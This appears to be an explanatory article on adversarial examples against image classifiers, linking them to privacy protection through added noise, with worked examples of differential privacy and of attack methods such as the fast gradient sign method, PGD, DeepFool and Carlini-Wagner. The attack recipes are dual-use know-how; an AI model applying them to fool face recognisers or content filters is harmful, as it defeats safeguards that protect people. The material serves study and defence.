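# Adversarial examples: why imperceptible changes mislead deep networks, and what this means for privacy through added noise

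## Classifiers, gradients and the noise used to protect privacy

An adversarial example is an input to a neural network, most often an image, that someone has changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the network give a wrong answer. An attacker could use such inputs against a face recogniser or a filter for banned pictures. Adversarial examples also matter for privacy, because engineers often protect personal data by adding small changes, usually random noise, to the data or to what a network computes from it. To judge whether the fragility of networks weakens that protection, we need a few definitions from machine learning and privacy theory.

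### Images, scores and loss

A colour image reaches a network as a list of numbers. Each pixel has three, for red, green and blue, and a file normally stores each of them as one byte, a whole number from 0 to 255. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes a collection of 60,000 photographs that is widely used in this field, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The pictures are 32 by 32 pixels and belong to ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks. Each picture takes up 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 bytes. Dividing every byte by 255 turns the picture into a vector x of d = 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a usual size for networks trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, d is 150,528.

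A classifier is a function that takes such a vector and returns one score per class; its answer is the class with the highest score. A deep network computes the scores in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear rule, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The results, called the layer's activations, are the input to the next layer. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a network of this kind with 60 million weights on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012).

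The activations in a late layer form the feature vector, which typically contains hundreds or thousands of numbers. The final classifier computes each class score as a weighted sum of these numbers, so the earlier layers must turn pixels into features that let a weighted sum separate the classes. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

The loss measures how wrong the network's output is for an image whose true class is y. It is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to y. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01.

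### One loss, two gradients

A gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each adjustable number, meaning how fast the loss changes as that number increases. To train a network, a program computes the gradient with respect to the weights on a batch of training images, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

An attacker leaves the weights alone and uses the gradient with respect to the input. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, write the two problems in the same notation, with θ for the weights and δ for the perturbation, the change added to the image pixel by pixel:

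training: choose θ to minimise loss(θ, x, y)

attack: choose δ, within a size limit, to maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y)

Backpropagation computes both gradients by working backwards from the loss through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus. For the input gradient, it continues past the first layer to the pixels. Anyone who has the weights can therefore compute the input gradient, which takes about as much computation as one step of training.

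The input gradient g gives a linear estimate of how a perturbation δ changes the loss. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes it as loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g·δ, where g·δ is the sum of each slope times the change in its pixel value. If one pixel value has a slope of 0.5, raising that value by 0.03 adds roughly 0.015 to the loss. The estimate is good only close to x, because the slopes change as the image does.

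### How large a small change is

Researchers mostly use two norms to measure the size of a perturbation. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size, in whichever norm is used, that an attacker may use.

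A common L∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. On the original 0–255 scale, this lets an attacker raise or lower every pixel value in an image by up to 8 levels, about 3 per cent of the range. A red value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128. Changing all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. On a 224 by 224 photograph, the same L∞ budget allows an L2 norm of up to about 12.2. Comparing budgets across different norms or image sizes therefore requires a conversion.

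Zhao treats both norms as explicit models of what an attacker can do, and says that neither is a perfect model of human perception. Rotating a photograph by two degrees changes many pixel values by a large amount, but people still see the same picture. Mądry and colleagues mention rotations and shifts among the perturbations that a norm misses. They also mention an alternative measure, which allows any image that produces similar activations inside a chosen reference network. The norms have stayed in use because they are simple to compute and make it clear whether an attack has stayed within its limit.

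### Sensitivity and differential privacy

Privacy researchers also study how much a small change in the input can change the output, but they do so for any computation on private data. For a function f that returns a number or a vector, two possible inputs D and D′ are neighbours if they differ only in the thing that needs protection, for instance two datasets identical except for one person's record. The sensitivity Δ of f is the largest distance between f(D) and f(D′) over all pairs of neighbours. For the average of 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1, replacing one person's number can change the result by at most 1/1,000, so Δ = 0.001.

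Differential privacy is a guarantee about a randomised computation M. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. For every pair of neighbours, and every set E of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^(ε_DP) · P[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ_DP.

The parameter ε_DP caps the factor by which one record can change the probability of any outcome. The parameter δ_DP is a small allowance for exceptions, and it has to be far below one over the number of records: an allowance of 1/1,000 on a dataset of 1,000 people would permit a system that publishes one random person's record in full. (The subscripts keep these two apart from the perturbation δ and its budget ε, which have nothing to do with them.)

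An old survey technique satisfies the definition using only coin tosses. Each participant tosses a coin in secret. If it lands tails, they truthfully answer whether they have some embarrassing trait. If it lands heads, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone with the trait says "yes" three times in four, and someone without it one time in four. These probabilities differ by a factor of 3, so ε_DP = ln 3, about 1.1, and δ_DP is zero. A single "yes" is only weak evidence that the person has the trait, but the researcher can still estimate the share of people who have it by doubling the share of "yes" answers and subtracting one half.

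For numerical results the usual tool is the Gaussian mechanism, which releases f(D) plus noise from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, drawn independently for each entry of the vector. For ε_DP below 1, this much noise is enough:

σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ_DP)) / ε_DP

In the earlier example of averaging 1,000 people's numbers, Δ = 0.001. For ε_DP = 0.5 and δ_DP = 0.00001, the square root is 4.845, so σ = 0.001 × 4.845 / 0.5, or about 0.0097. A true average of 0.42 will usually come out between 0.41 and 0.43, which is accurate enough for most purposes. The noise is small because each person has little influence on the average. With only 100 people, the sensitivity and the noise are both ten times larger, and the released figure is close to useless.

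The formula comes from comparing two normal distributions, one for the output on D and one for the output on D′. Both have standard deviation σ, and their centres are a distance r apart. Someone who sees the output has to decide which distribution it came from. Balle and Wang recall that the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, known as the privacy loss, is normally distributed with mean r²/(2σ²). Doubling r at the same noise level therefore quadruples the average loss. The classical proof replaces r with its largest possible value, Δ, and sets σ large enough that the loss exceeds ε_DP with probability at most δ_DP.

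That proof requires somewhat more noise than necessary. Balle and Wang replace it with an exact condition, which lowers σ in the example above from 0.0097 to about 0.0070. They also prove that the formula cannot hold for arbitrarily large ε_DP, because the noise must always be at least Δ/√(2ε_DP). At ε_DP = 50 and the same δ_DP, the formula gives 0.097Δ, but the guarantee needs at least 0.1Δ.

Values of ε_DP far above 1 are common in practice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) reports in its survey of attacks on machine learning that the 2020 US Census release used ε_DP = 19.61. Taken literally, this value lets one record change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 330 million, which is almost no guarantee. That reading may be too pessimistic, because a single pair (ε_DP, δ_DP) can suggest that highly accurate attacks exist when they might not,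 as Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*. A large ε_DP therefore proves little by itself, and NIST recommends that developers also attack their own systems to measure what leaks. Buyers have a harder time checking privacy claims. When NIST announced *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), it gave the example of a vendor who promises that nobody can be re-identified, a claim that is hard to assess while the field lacks standards.

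### Where the perturbation goes

Privacy perturbations enter a machine-learning system at four places, and they protect different things from different people.

| Place | What the perturbation should hide | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| The input | Private details in a picture that a user sends for classification | The operator of the service that receives it |
| The feature vector | The picture behind the activations, and any traits the task does not need | The operator of the server that finishes the computation |
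| The training gradients | Whether one record was in the training data, and what it contained | Anyone who can query or download the trained network |
| The published photograph | A person's face or an artist's style | Companies that collect pictures to train networks of their own |

The calculation for the Gaussian mechanism gives very different results in these cases. Training resembles the average over many people because each record contributes one gradient among many. DP-SGD, which NIST calls the most widely used method, limits the length of each gradient before adding noise to the sum.

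A single picture cannot be hidden among other people's data. To keep the operator from learning which picture a user sent, any two pictures must count as neighbours, and two CIFAR-10 images can be as far apart as √3,072, about 55.4. With the parameters of the earlier example, σ is roughly 537 on pixel values that run from 0 to 1, which is too much noise for the picture to be classified. Keeping the picture usable requires far less noise, which means accepting either a narrower guarantee, such as one that covers only pictures very close to each other, or no guarantee. Adding noise to a feature vector raises the same difficulty, and the vector's sensitivity also depends on the network that computes it.

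Weak noise is also easier to remove than it looks. Balle and Wang consider the simplest case, where the true values vary around zero with variance w² and the noise has variance σ². Multiplying the noisy values by w²/(w² + σ²) reduces the mean squared error by the same factor, which halves the error when the two variances are equal. Real images can be cleaned more effectively because neighbouring pixels tend to resemble each other. When the noise comes without a privacy guarantee, such cleaning is an attack, because it recovers some of the information the noise was meant to hide. Under differential privacy it does no harm, since no later computation on the output can weaken the guarantee, and it gives the user a more accurate result.

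Unlike the random noise used in differential privacy, the perturbation added to a published photograph, called a cloak, is usually optimised against some network. Its purpose is to make other people's models fail, and the guarantees of differential privacy don't cover it.

Two attacks are used to test whether a trained network leaks its training data. Membership inference guesses whether a given record was in the training data. A correct guess can itself be damaging if, for example, everyone in the data has the same rare disease. Model inversion uses a trained model to reconstruct recognisable images of the classes it was trained on, and in a face recogniser each class is a person. NIST notes that differential privacy, by definition, limits how well membership inference can succeed. It applies less directly to model inversion, because the guarantee usually covers one record and a class may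 contain many. When δ_DP is zero, a guarantee of ε_DP for one photograph weakens to ten times ε_DP for a person with ten photographs in the data, and the reconstruction may not depend on any single photograph.

Adversarial examples suggest that a network's sensitivity to tiny changes may undermine these protections. If a change too small to see can flip a network's answer, an engineer who wants accurate answers seems able to add only a little noise, which may leave most of the private detail in place.

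## What an adversarial example is, and why random noise is different

Spammers have long altered their messages to get past filters, and researchers have studied such evasion since at least 2004, at first mostly with simple classifiers. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) gave a method for attacking any classifier whose score has a gradient. The attacker starts from an input the classifier flags and changes it step by step in the direction that lowers the score, staying within a fixed distance of the original.

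One of their targets was a filter for malicious PDF files that counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred. Removing content can break a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords. When the filter was a linear classifier, five to ten additions almost always made a malicious file pass as clean. The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker could not see the filter's weights and had to train a substitute on 100 files, using the real filter's outputs as labels.

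Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". For an image x and a wrong class, they looked for the perturbation δ with the smallest L2 norm that makes the network assign x + δ to that class, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They found a hard-to-see perturbation for every image they tried on every network they studied. They made the ImageNet network of Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton classify photographs of various objects as ostriches. Over 64 images, the root-mean-square change to a pixel value averaged 0.0065, or less than 2 levels on the 0–255 scale. Some of the perturbed images also fooled other networks, including ones trained on different data, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

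### The definition and robust accuracy

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that works. Most later research fixes the budget first and looks for any perturbation within it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give the usual definition. For an image x with true class y, an adversarial perturbation δ meets two conditions:

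the class with the highest score for x + δ is not y

‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation in the chosen norm. Any wrong answer meets the first condition, but in a targeted attack, like the one that produced the ostriches, the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance.

The definition assumes that x + δ still belongs to class y. A large enough perturbation could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and "dog" would then be correct. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) count an answer as a mistake if it differs from the label that people gave the original image, and they keep perturbations small enough for that label to stay valid. They also point out that the definition does not require the change to be invisible. If it did, adversarial examples for humans would be impossible, because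 anything that changes a person's answer changes what the person perceives.

Robust accuracy is ideally the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Researchers cannot search every allowed perturbation, so they run the strongest attacks they have and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. Salvatore and colleagues note that this gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where the others failed.

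A network's measured robustness can differ by several percentage points depending on the attack. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list results for an ImageNet network that its developers had trained to resist attacks. It classifies 71.0 per cent of 1,000 photographs correctly. At an L∞ budget of 4/255, its accuracy falls to 46.5 per cent under one gradient attack and 42.2 per cent under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Networks without such training usually do far worse under attack. Salvatore and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that has an accuracy of 94.78 per cent and a robust accuracy of zero.

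### Other ways in which networks fail

Fog, blur and camera noise also cause mistakes. Researchers call these changes corruptions, and nobody selects them to mislead a particular network. They can still be hard to see. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested an ImageNet network on photographs with strong Gaussian noise, and it got 57 per cent right. It got 10 per cent right on JPEG-compressed copies of the noisy photographs, although people can hardly tell the two versions apart. The network had recognised one space shuttle with 99 per cent probability, but labelled it a submarine after compression.

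An adversarial example therefore differs from a corruption in how it arises, and the two need different tests. Researchers measure a network's average error over random corruptions, but they test it against attacks by looking for the worst case within a size limit. A network can improve on one test and get worse on the other. Ford and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples was 55 per cent accurate under the most severe loss of contrast, compared with 85 per cent for an ordinary network.

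An attacker can also work without an original photograph. Salvatore and colleagues started from random pixels and adjusted them until a network gave "cat" a probability above 0.9. The results still look like noise to a person. The definition above does not cover these images, because they have no true class for the network's answer to differ from.

A patch attack changes only a small area of the picture, but it can change that area by any amount. Elsayed and colleagues reproduce a well-known patch that makes networks classify images as "toaster" from many viewpoints. People can easily see the patch, and it looks a little like a toaster.

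All these attacks leave the network unchanged. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data, for instance to plant a backdoor, and the developer ends up with a faulty network. Biggio and Roli distinguish evasion at test time from poisoning at training time in their survey *Wild Patterns* (2017). Cloaks on published photographs can work either way. Some make an existing network misread the picture, and others spoil the training of a future one.

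### How well a norm matches what people see

Shifting a 224 by 224 pixel photograph left by one pixel is a change nobody will notice. But where a dark roof meets a bright sky, a pixel value can change by almost 1, about 30 times the common L∞ budget of 8/255. If neighbouring pixel values typically differ by 0.05, the shift also has an L2 norm of about 0.05 × √150,528, or 19, while the L∞ budget allows at most 12.2. A network with high robust accuracy in either norm may still fail on the shifted picture.

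Some changes with a small norm are visible. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked people to spot adversarial perturbations at budgets between 1/255 and 8/255. People almost always missed the weakest ones but noticed stronger ones fairly often. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so it does not guarantee that a perturbation is imperceptible. An L∞ budget also sets the same limit for every pixel, but Elsayed and colleagues observe that a small change can look larger in a dark region.

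Perturbations at the other extreme are invisible. In an often reproduced example, a network labels an image of a panda "gibbon" after each pixel value changes by less than 1/255, which is too small a change for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store.

### Adversarial images and human observers

People also make mistakes on adversarial images when they have little time to look. Elsayed and colleagues computed perturbations against ten ImageNet networks at once, some with an extra first layer that blurs the picture roughly as the human eye does. Each pixel value could change by at most 32 levels out of 255 (the L∞ budget), which is easy to see, but a person with enough time still recognises the original class. The 38 participants saw each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns, and chose between two answers such as "cat" and "dog".

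As a control, the researchers flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the image. This kept its norm and much the same texture, but its pattern no longer lined up with the picture. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two networks kept aside for testing on fewer than 1.5 per cent of images, while attacks with the unflipped ones succeeded against these networks 57 to 89 per cent of the time.

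People also made more mistakes on the adversarial images than on the flipped controls. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) puts the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. Part of it may come from perturbations that cover up important details, because a smaller difference remained when there was no time limit. People then confused cats and dogs in 13.5 per cent of adversarial images and 8.9 per cent of controls. In another test by Elsayed and colleagues, neither answer was right. People might have to choose between "cat" and "dog" for an image of an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". They picked the attacker's target more often than chance, which covered details cannot explain.

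Veerabadran and colleagues later tested much smaller perturbations, with budgets of 2 to 16 levels and no time limit. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, one perturbed towards one class, such as "cat", and the other towards a second class, such as "truck". The researchers sometimes asked which looked more like a cat and sometimes which looked more like a truck. Someone who preferred the sharper picture would choose the same one both times and score 50 per cent. At a budget of 2 levels, people chose in line with the perturbation on 52 per cent of trials. A network that the researchers had not used to compute the perturbations did so on 85.3 per cent. The effect on people is statistically reliable but tiny, whereas a network under attack changes its answer outright.

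Researchers disagree about how closely people's labels for stranger images match a network's. Zhou and Firestone, in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), found that people could often predict the label a network would give to pictures such as television static and collages of object parts. Dujmović and colleagues, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), found that agreement fell almost to chance once they controlled the choice of images and answer options. They think participants had made educated guesses from colour and other superficial cues. This objection applies less to the paired photographs used by Veerabadran and colleagues, because both versions show the same scene.

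Training a network to resist small perturbations does not give it human categories either. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust networks gave different answers, and asked 60 people to choose between those answers. Each of the four networks in the study matched people's choices about half the time, but the average had to be 50 per cent because exactly one of the two networks agrees with any choice a person makes. Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that the researchers had not used to make the pictures. These agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time.

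### Why random noise of the same size does so little

The upside-down perturbations failed against networks even though they were as large as the originals. A linear classifier can explain why direction matters so much. Let its score be s = w·x, where a positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog", and let each of the d weights be either +a or −a.

An attacker who wants to lower the score reduces every pixel value that has a positive weight by ε and raises every other one by ε. Each change lowers the score by εa, and together they lower it by

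εa · d.

Now suppose that coin tosses decide whether each pixel value goes up or down. Most of the contributions cancel out. Their sum has mean zero and variance d(εa)², so its standard deviation is

εa · √d.

The chosen perturbation moves the score √d times as far as this standard deviation, although the random perturbation has the same L∞ and L2 norms. √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 388 for a 224-by-224-pixel photograph.

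For example, take a CIFAR-10 picture of a cat with a score of 0.5, weights of size 0.01 and a budget of 8/255. An attacker can lower the score by 0.96, which is enough to change the label from cat to dog. Changes of the same size with random signs typically move the score by only about 0.017. Changing the label this way would take a deviation of 29 standard deviations, which will never happen in practice.

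Real weights vary in size, which narrows the gap somewhat for an L∞ budget. If the weights follow a normal distribution, the factor is about 0.8√d, or 44 for CIFAR-10. For an L2 budget, the factor is √d whatever the weights are. The best perturbation of a given length points along w, while a random one of the same length is almost perpendicular to w and so barely changes the score.

Szegedy and colleagues saw a similar contrast in networks that read handwritten digits. Adversarial perturbations with a root-mean-square change of 0.058 per pixel reduced the accuracy of one small network to zero. Larger Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, caused no errors in the same network. At a standard deviation of 1, people could hardly read the digits, but a network still got 51 per cent right.

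### From errors in noise to the nearest mistake

The argument also works in reverse: the error rate under random noise gives an estimate of how close the nearest adversarial example is. Ford and colleagues start with a flat boundary between right and wrong answers, so that all the mistakes lie in a half-space on its far side. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of a correctly classified image. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary can cause a mistake. That part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. If a share μ of the noisy copies end up on the wrong side, the distance to the boundary is

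−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability μ. For μ = 0.01 it is −2.33. With σ = 0.1 and a 1 per cent error rate, the boundary is therefore only 0.23 away.

The noise vector is much longer, because it has a component for every pixel value. Its length is close to σ√d, about 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 39 for a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. In the photograph, a perturbation of length 0.23 in the right direction can do what random noise of length 39 does only once in a hundred tries.

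Deep networks do not have perfectly flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. Most of the distances they found with a gradient attack were close to the prediction. The match is rougher for individual images. Under noise with σ = 0.08, one network mistook a panda for a miniature poodle in 0.1 per cent of cases. The formula predicts that the nearest image the network would label a miniature poodle is 0.246 away, but the attack found one 0.189 away. When any wrong label counted, the attack found an image labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, 0.024 away.

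Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that holds for boundaries of any shape. If a share μ of the noisy copies of an image is misclassified, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of a mistake. A flat boundary keeps the copies as far from mistakes as the theorem allows. The theorem does not bound the clean image's distance from a mistake, but it shows that a classifier that makes some errors in noise cannot keep most noisy copies far from a mistake. To keep the typical noisy copy 0.5 away from a mistake at σ = 0.1, a classifier could make at most about one error in 3.5 million noisy copies. Ford and colleagues conclude that the closeness of adversarial examples is unsurprising given how often networks err in noise. Their argument does not explain why training leaves those errors.

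### Curved boundaries and partly random perturbations

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how flat a boundary has to be for the √d ratio to hold. They measure curvature by the largest ball that touches the boundary from one side without crossing it, so a larger ball means a flatter boundary. If the curvature is small enough relative to the distance from the image to the boundary, random noise has to be about √d times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the answer. A strongly curved boundary could wrap around the image, and much shorter random noise would then cross it.

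Fawzi and colleagues also studied an attacker who can combine only m randomly chosen directions out of d. Such an attacker needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as long as the smallest one that changes the network's answer. With 1 per cent of the directions, the perturbation is only ten times as long and can still be too small to see. They tested this prediction on two networks for small images and two for ImageNet, with m ranging from d down to d/100. On average, the measured lengths were within about 10 per cent of the predicted ones. They also built a perturbation entirely out of faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", which changed the network's answer to "pineapple" although the picture looked the same.

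Curvature is hard to measure in so many dimensions, so the evidence that real boundaries are flat enough comes mainly from two-dimensional slices and the accuracy of the predictions. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derives similar bounds for other kinds of random noise and finds that they accurately predict the robustness of deep image classifiers.

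A network that fails under an adversarial perturbation of length 0.23 may tolerate random noise more than twenty times as long. An engineer who wants to protect a picture with random noise therefore doesn't have to use very weak noise just because adversarial examples exist.

But this tolerance has limits. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations* that Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 32 percentage points. Noise of that strength also gives very little formal privacy. At the ε_DP of 0.5 and δ_DP of 0.00001 used earlier, the guarantee covers only pictures within about 0.01 of each other, such as two that differ by two levels in a single pixel value. Even a perfectly robust network would not change this, because the noise required depends on the distance between the pictures, not on the network.

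### Large changes that a network ignores

In the linear example, a perturbation exactly perpendicular to w leaves the score unchanged, whatever its length. Chen and colleagues call such changes harmless perturbations and show how to find them in deep networks. If a network's first layer maps n pixel values linearly to m activations, and n is greater than m, then at least n − m independent directions have no effect on the activations, and therefore none on the network's answer. A first layer that turns the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture into 768 activations leaves at least 2,304 such directions. A first layer with more outputs than inputs may leave none.

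Chen and colleagues compared several perturbations on a ResNet-50, a common type of image classifier. At the smallest size they tested, Gaussian noise moved the network's outputs by 0.12 and an adversarial perturbation moved them by 6.2. At 32 times that size, the figures were 5.0 and 11.3. Harmless perturbations moved the outputs by no more than rounding error at any size.

They propose using this to protect privacy. A user who has the network's weights could add a huge harmless perturbation to a picture, so that people no longer recognise it, and send the result to a server for classification without loss of accuracy. In their test, the perturbation hid the original better than Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 on only one of two automatic measures of visual similarity.

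A more serious problem arises if the operator of the server wants to see the picture. The operator also has the weights and can compute which directions are harmless. Removing everything in those directions deletes the perturbation and leaves the rest of the original picture unchanged. Chen and colleagues reply that infinitely many images share this remainder, so the operator cannot tell which one the user started from. But most of those images look nothing like photographs, and an operator who knows what photographs look like can rule them out. The operator also sees every activation that the original picture would have produced, including any that reveal private details. A perturbation large enough to hide a picture from people can therefore hide almost nothing from the operator.

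## How adversarial examples are computed

An attacker who has the weights can use the input gradient to compute an adversarial example. Some attacks raise the loss as much as possible within a fixed limit on the perturbation's size, and others search for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer.

### The first optimisation method

A network's answer jumps from one class to another, and a jump has no slope for a gradient method to follow. In their search for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong class t, Szegedy and colleagues therefore used the loss for class t, which falls smoothly as the probability of t rises:

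minimise c · ‖δ‖ + loss(θ, x + δ, t), keeping every pixel value of x + δ between 0 and 1

If the weight c is too large, δ stays too small to change the network's answer, and if c is too small, δ grows larger than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues therefore repeated the search for different values of c, each time using L-BFGS, a general optimisation method that estimates from recent gradients how the slopes themselves change. This would find the exact solution if the loss had a single minimum, but the loss of a deep network has many, so the result is an approximation.

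The search was also slow. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports that it took more than 50 seconds per image on a laptop for one CIFAR-10 network.

### A single step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with one formula, the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input, and "sign" replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0. Every pixel value moves by the full L∞ budget in whichever direction raises the loss. No perturbation within the budget raises the loss of a linear classifier more. How well the step works on a deep network depends on how accurate the linear estimate of the loss is, but computing the step requires only one gradient.

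The panda mentioned earlier comes from this paper. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, labelled the original photograph "panda" with a probability of 57.7 per cent. Goodfellow and colleagues added a perturbation with an ε of 0.007 on the network's input scale, roughly the smallest step in an 8-bit image, and the network then labelled the photograph "gibbon" with a probability of 99.3 per cent. The perturbation is coloured static rather than a faint picture of a gibbon. When it is shown alone, the network labels it "nematode" with a probability of 8.2 per cent.

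An example with two inputs shows how a single step can miss. Let the score be

s = 0.19 + x₁² − x₂,

and let the classifier be wrong whenever s is below 0. The attacker starts at (0.05, 0), where s = 0.1925, and may change each input by up to 0.2. The slopes there are 2x₁ = 0.1 and −1, so the attacker lowers x₁ by 0.2 and raises x₂ by 0.2. The linear estimate says that s will fall by 0.02 + 0.2 = 0.22, to −0.0275. But the step lands at (−0.15, 0.2), where

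s = 0.19 + 0.0225 − 0.2 = 0.0125,

and the classifier is still right. The slope in x₁ shrinks to zero at x₁ = 0 and then changes sign, so most of the move in x₁ made the score higher.

### Many small steps

The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced this version. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied it under the name projected gradient descent (PGD) and started it from random points within the budget. Each step replaces the current image x′ with

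Π( x′ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x′, y)) ),

where α is the step size. The projection Π takes any pixel value that has moved more than ε from the original and sets it back to the nearest allowed value.

With steps of 0.05 from the original point, the attack on the two-input classifier goes as follows.

| Step | x₁ | x₂ | Slopes at this point | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 and −1 | 0.1925 |
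| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 and −1 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 and −1 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 and −1 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 and −1 | −0.01 |

After the first step the slope in x₁ is zero, so x₁ stays where it is. After the fourth step, the model misclassifies the input. A fifth step would take x₂ to 0.25, and the projection would return it to 0.2. No point within the budget has a lower score, because x₁² cannot be negative and x₂ cannot exceed 0.2.

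An attack on a deep network isn't guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because it can stop at one that is only the worst in its neighbourhood. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, often almost perpendicular to each other, but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find a much higher loss.

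The extra steps clearly lower measured robustness. On a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks, accuracy was 56.1 per cent after a single sign step with a budget of 8/255. It fell to 50.0 per cent with seven steps of PGD and 45.8 per cent with twenty.

### Finding the nearest mistake

DeepFool, the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, has no fixed budget. It looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the answer. For two classes separated by s = 0, it treats the score as linear around the current point and moves straight to the place where that linear estimate reaches zero:

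δ = −s · ∇ₓs / ‖∇ₓs‖²

DeepFool repeats this step until the answer changes, then lengthens the whole perturbation by 2 per cent to get past the boundary. In the two-input example, the first step leads from (0.05, 0) to about (0.031, 0.191), where s is only 0.0004. The second step almost reaches the boundary, at a distance of 0.1919 from the start. The nearest boundary point is 0.1918 away, so the result is close to optimal but not exactly optimal. With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each competing class in the same way and steps towards the nearest.

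DeepFool found slightly smaller perturbations than L-BFGS and took about 1 second instead of more than 50 on the slow CIFAR-10 network. On GoogLeNet, the length of its perturbations averaged 0.19 per cent of the image's length, compared with 4.7 per cent for the fast gradient sign method. This second comparison favours DeepFool because the sign method limits the L∞ norm, not the length. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also gave the sign method one ε for all images, large enough to change the network's answer on 90 per cent of them.

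Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the optimisation problem of 2013 and asked why it had worked poorly. Their attack for the L2 norm solves

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f = max( highest other score − score of t, −κ )

The network computes these scores before applying the softmax function. With κ = 0, the second term falls to zero as soon as t has the highest score, which leaves only the length of δ to minimize. A positive κ makes the search continue until t's score exceeds the next highest by κ.

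"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" compares seven versions of f, the term that pushes the image toward misclassification. The best version found perturbations about a third as long as the worst, which was the ordinary loss that earlier researchers had used most. The slope of that loss was about one millionth near the original image, because the network was so sure of its answer, but about one half near the adversarial example. A value of c, the weight on f, that was large enough to get the search moving was therefore far too large later on, when the length of the perturbation δ had almost no effect on the search.

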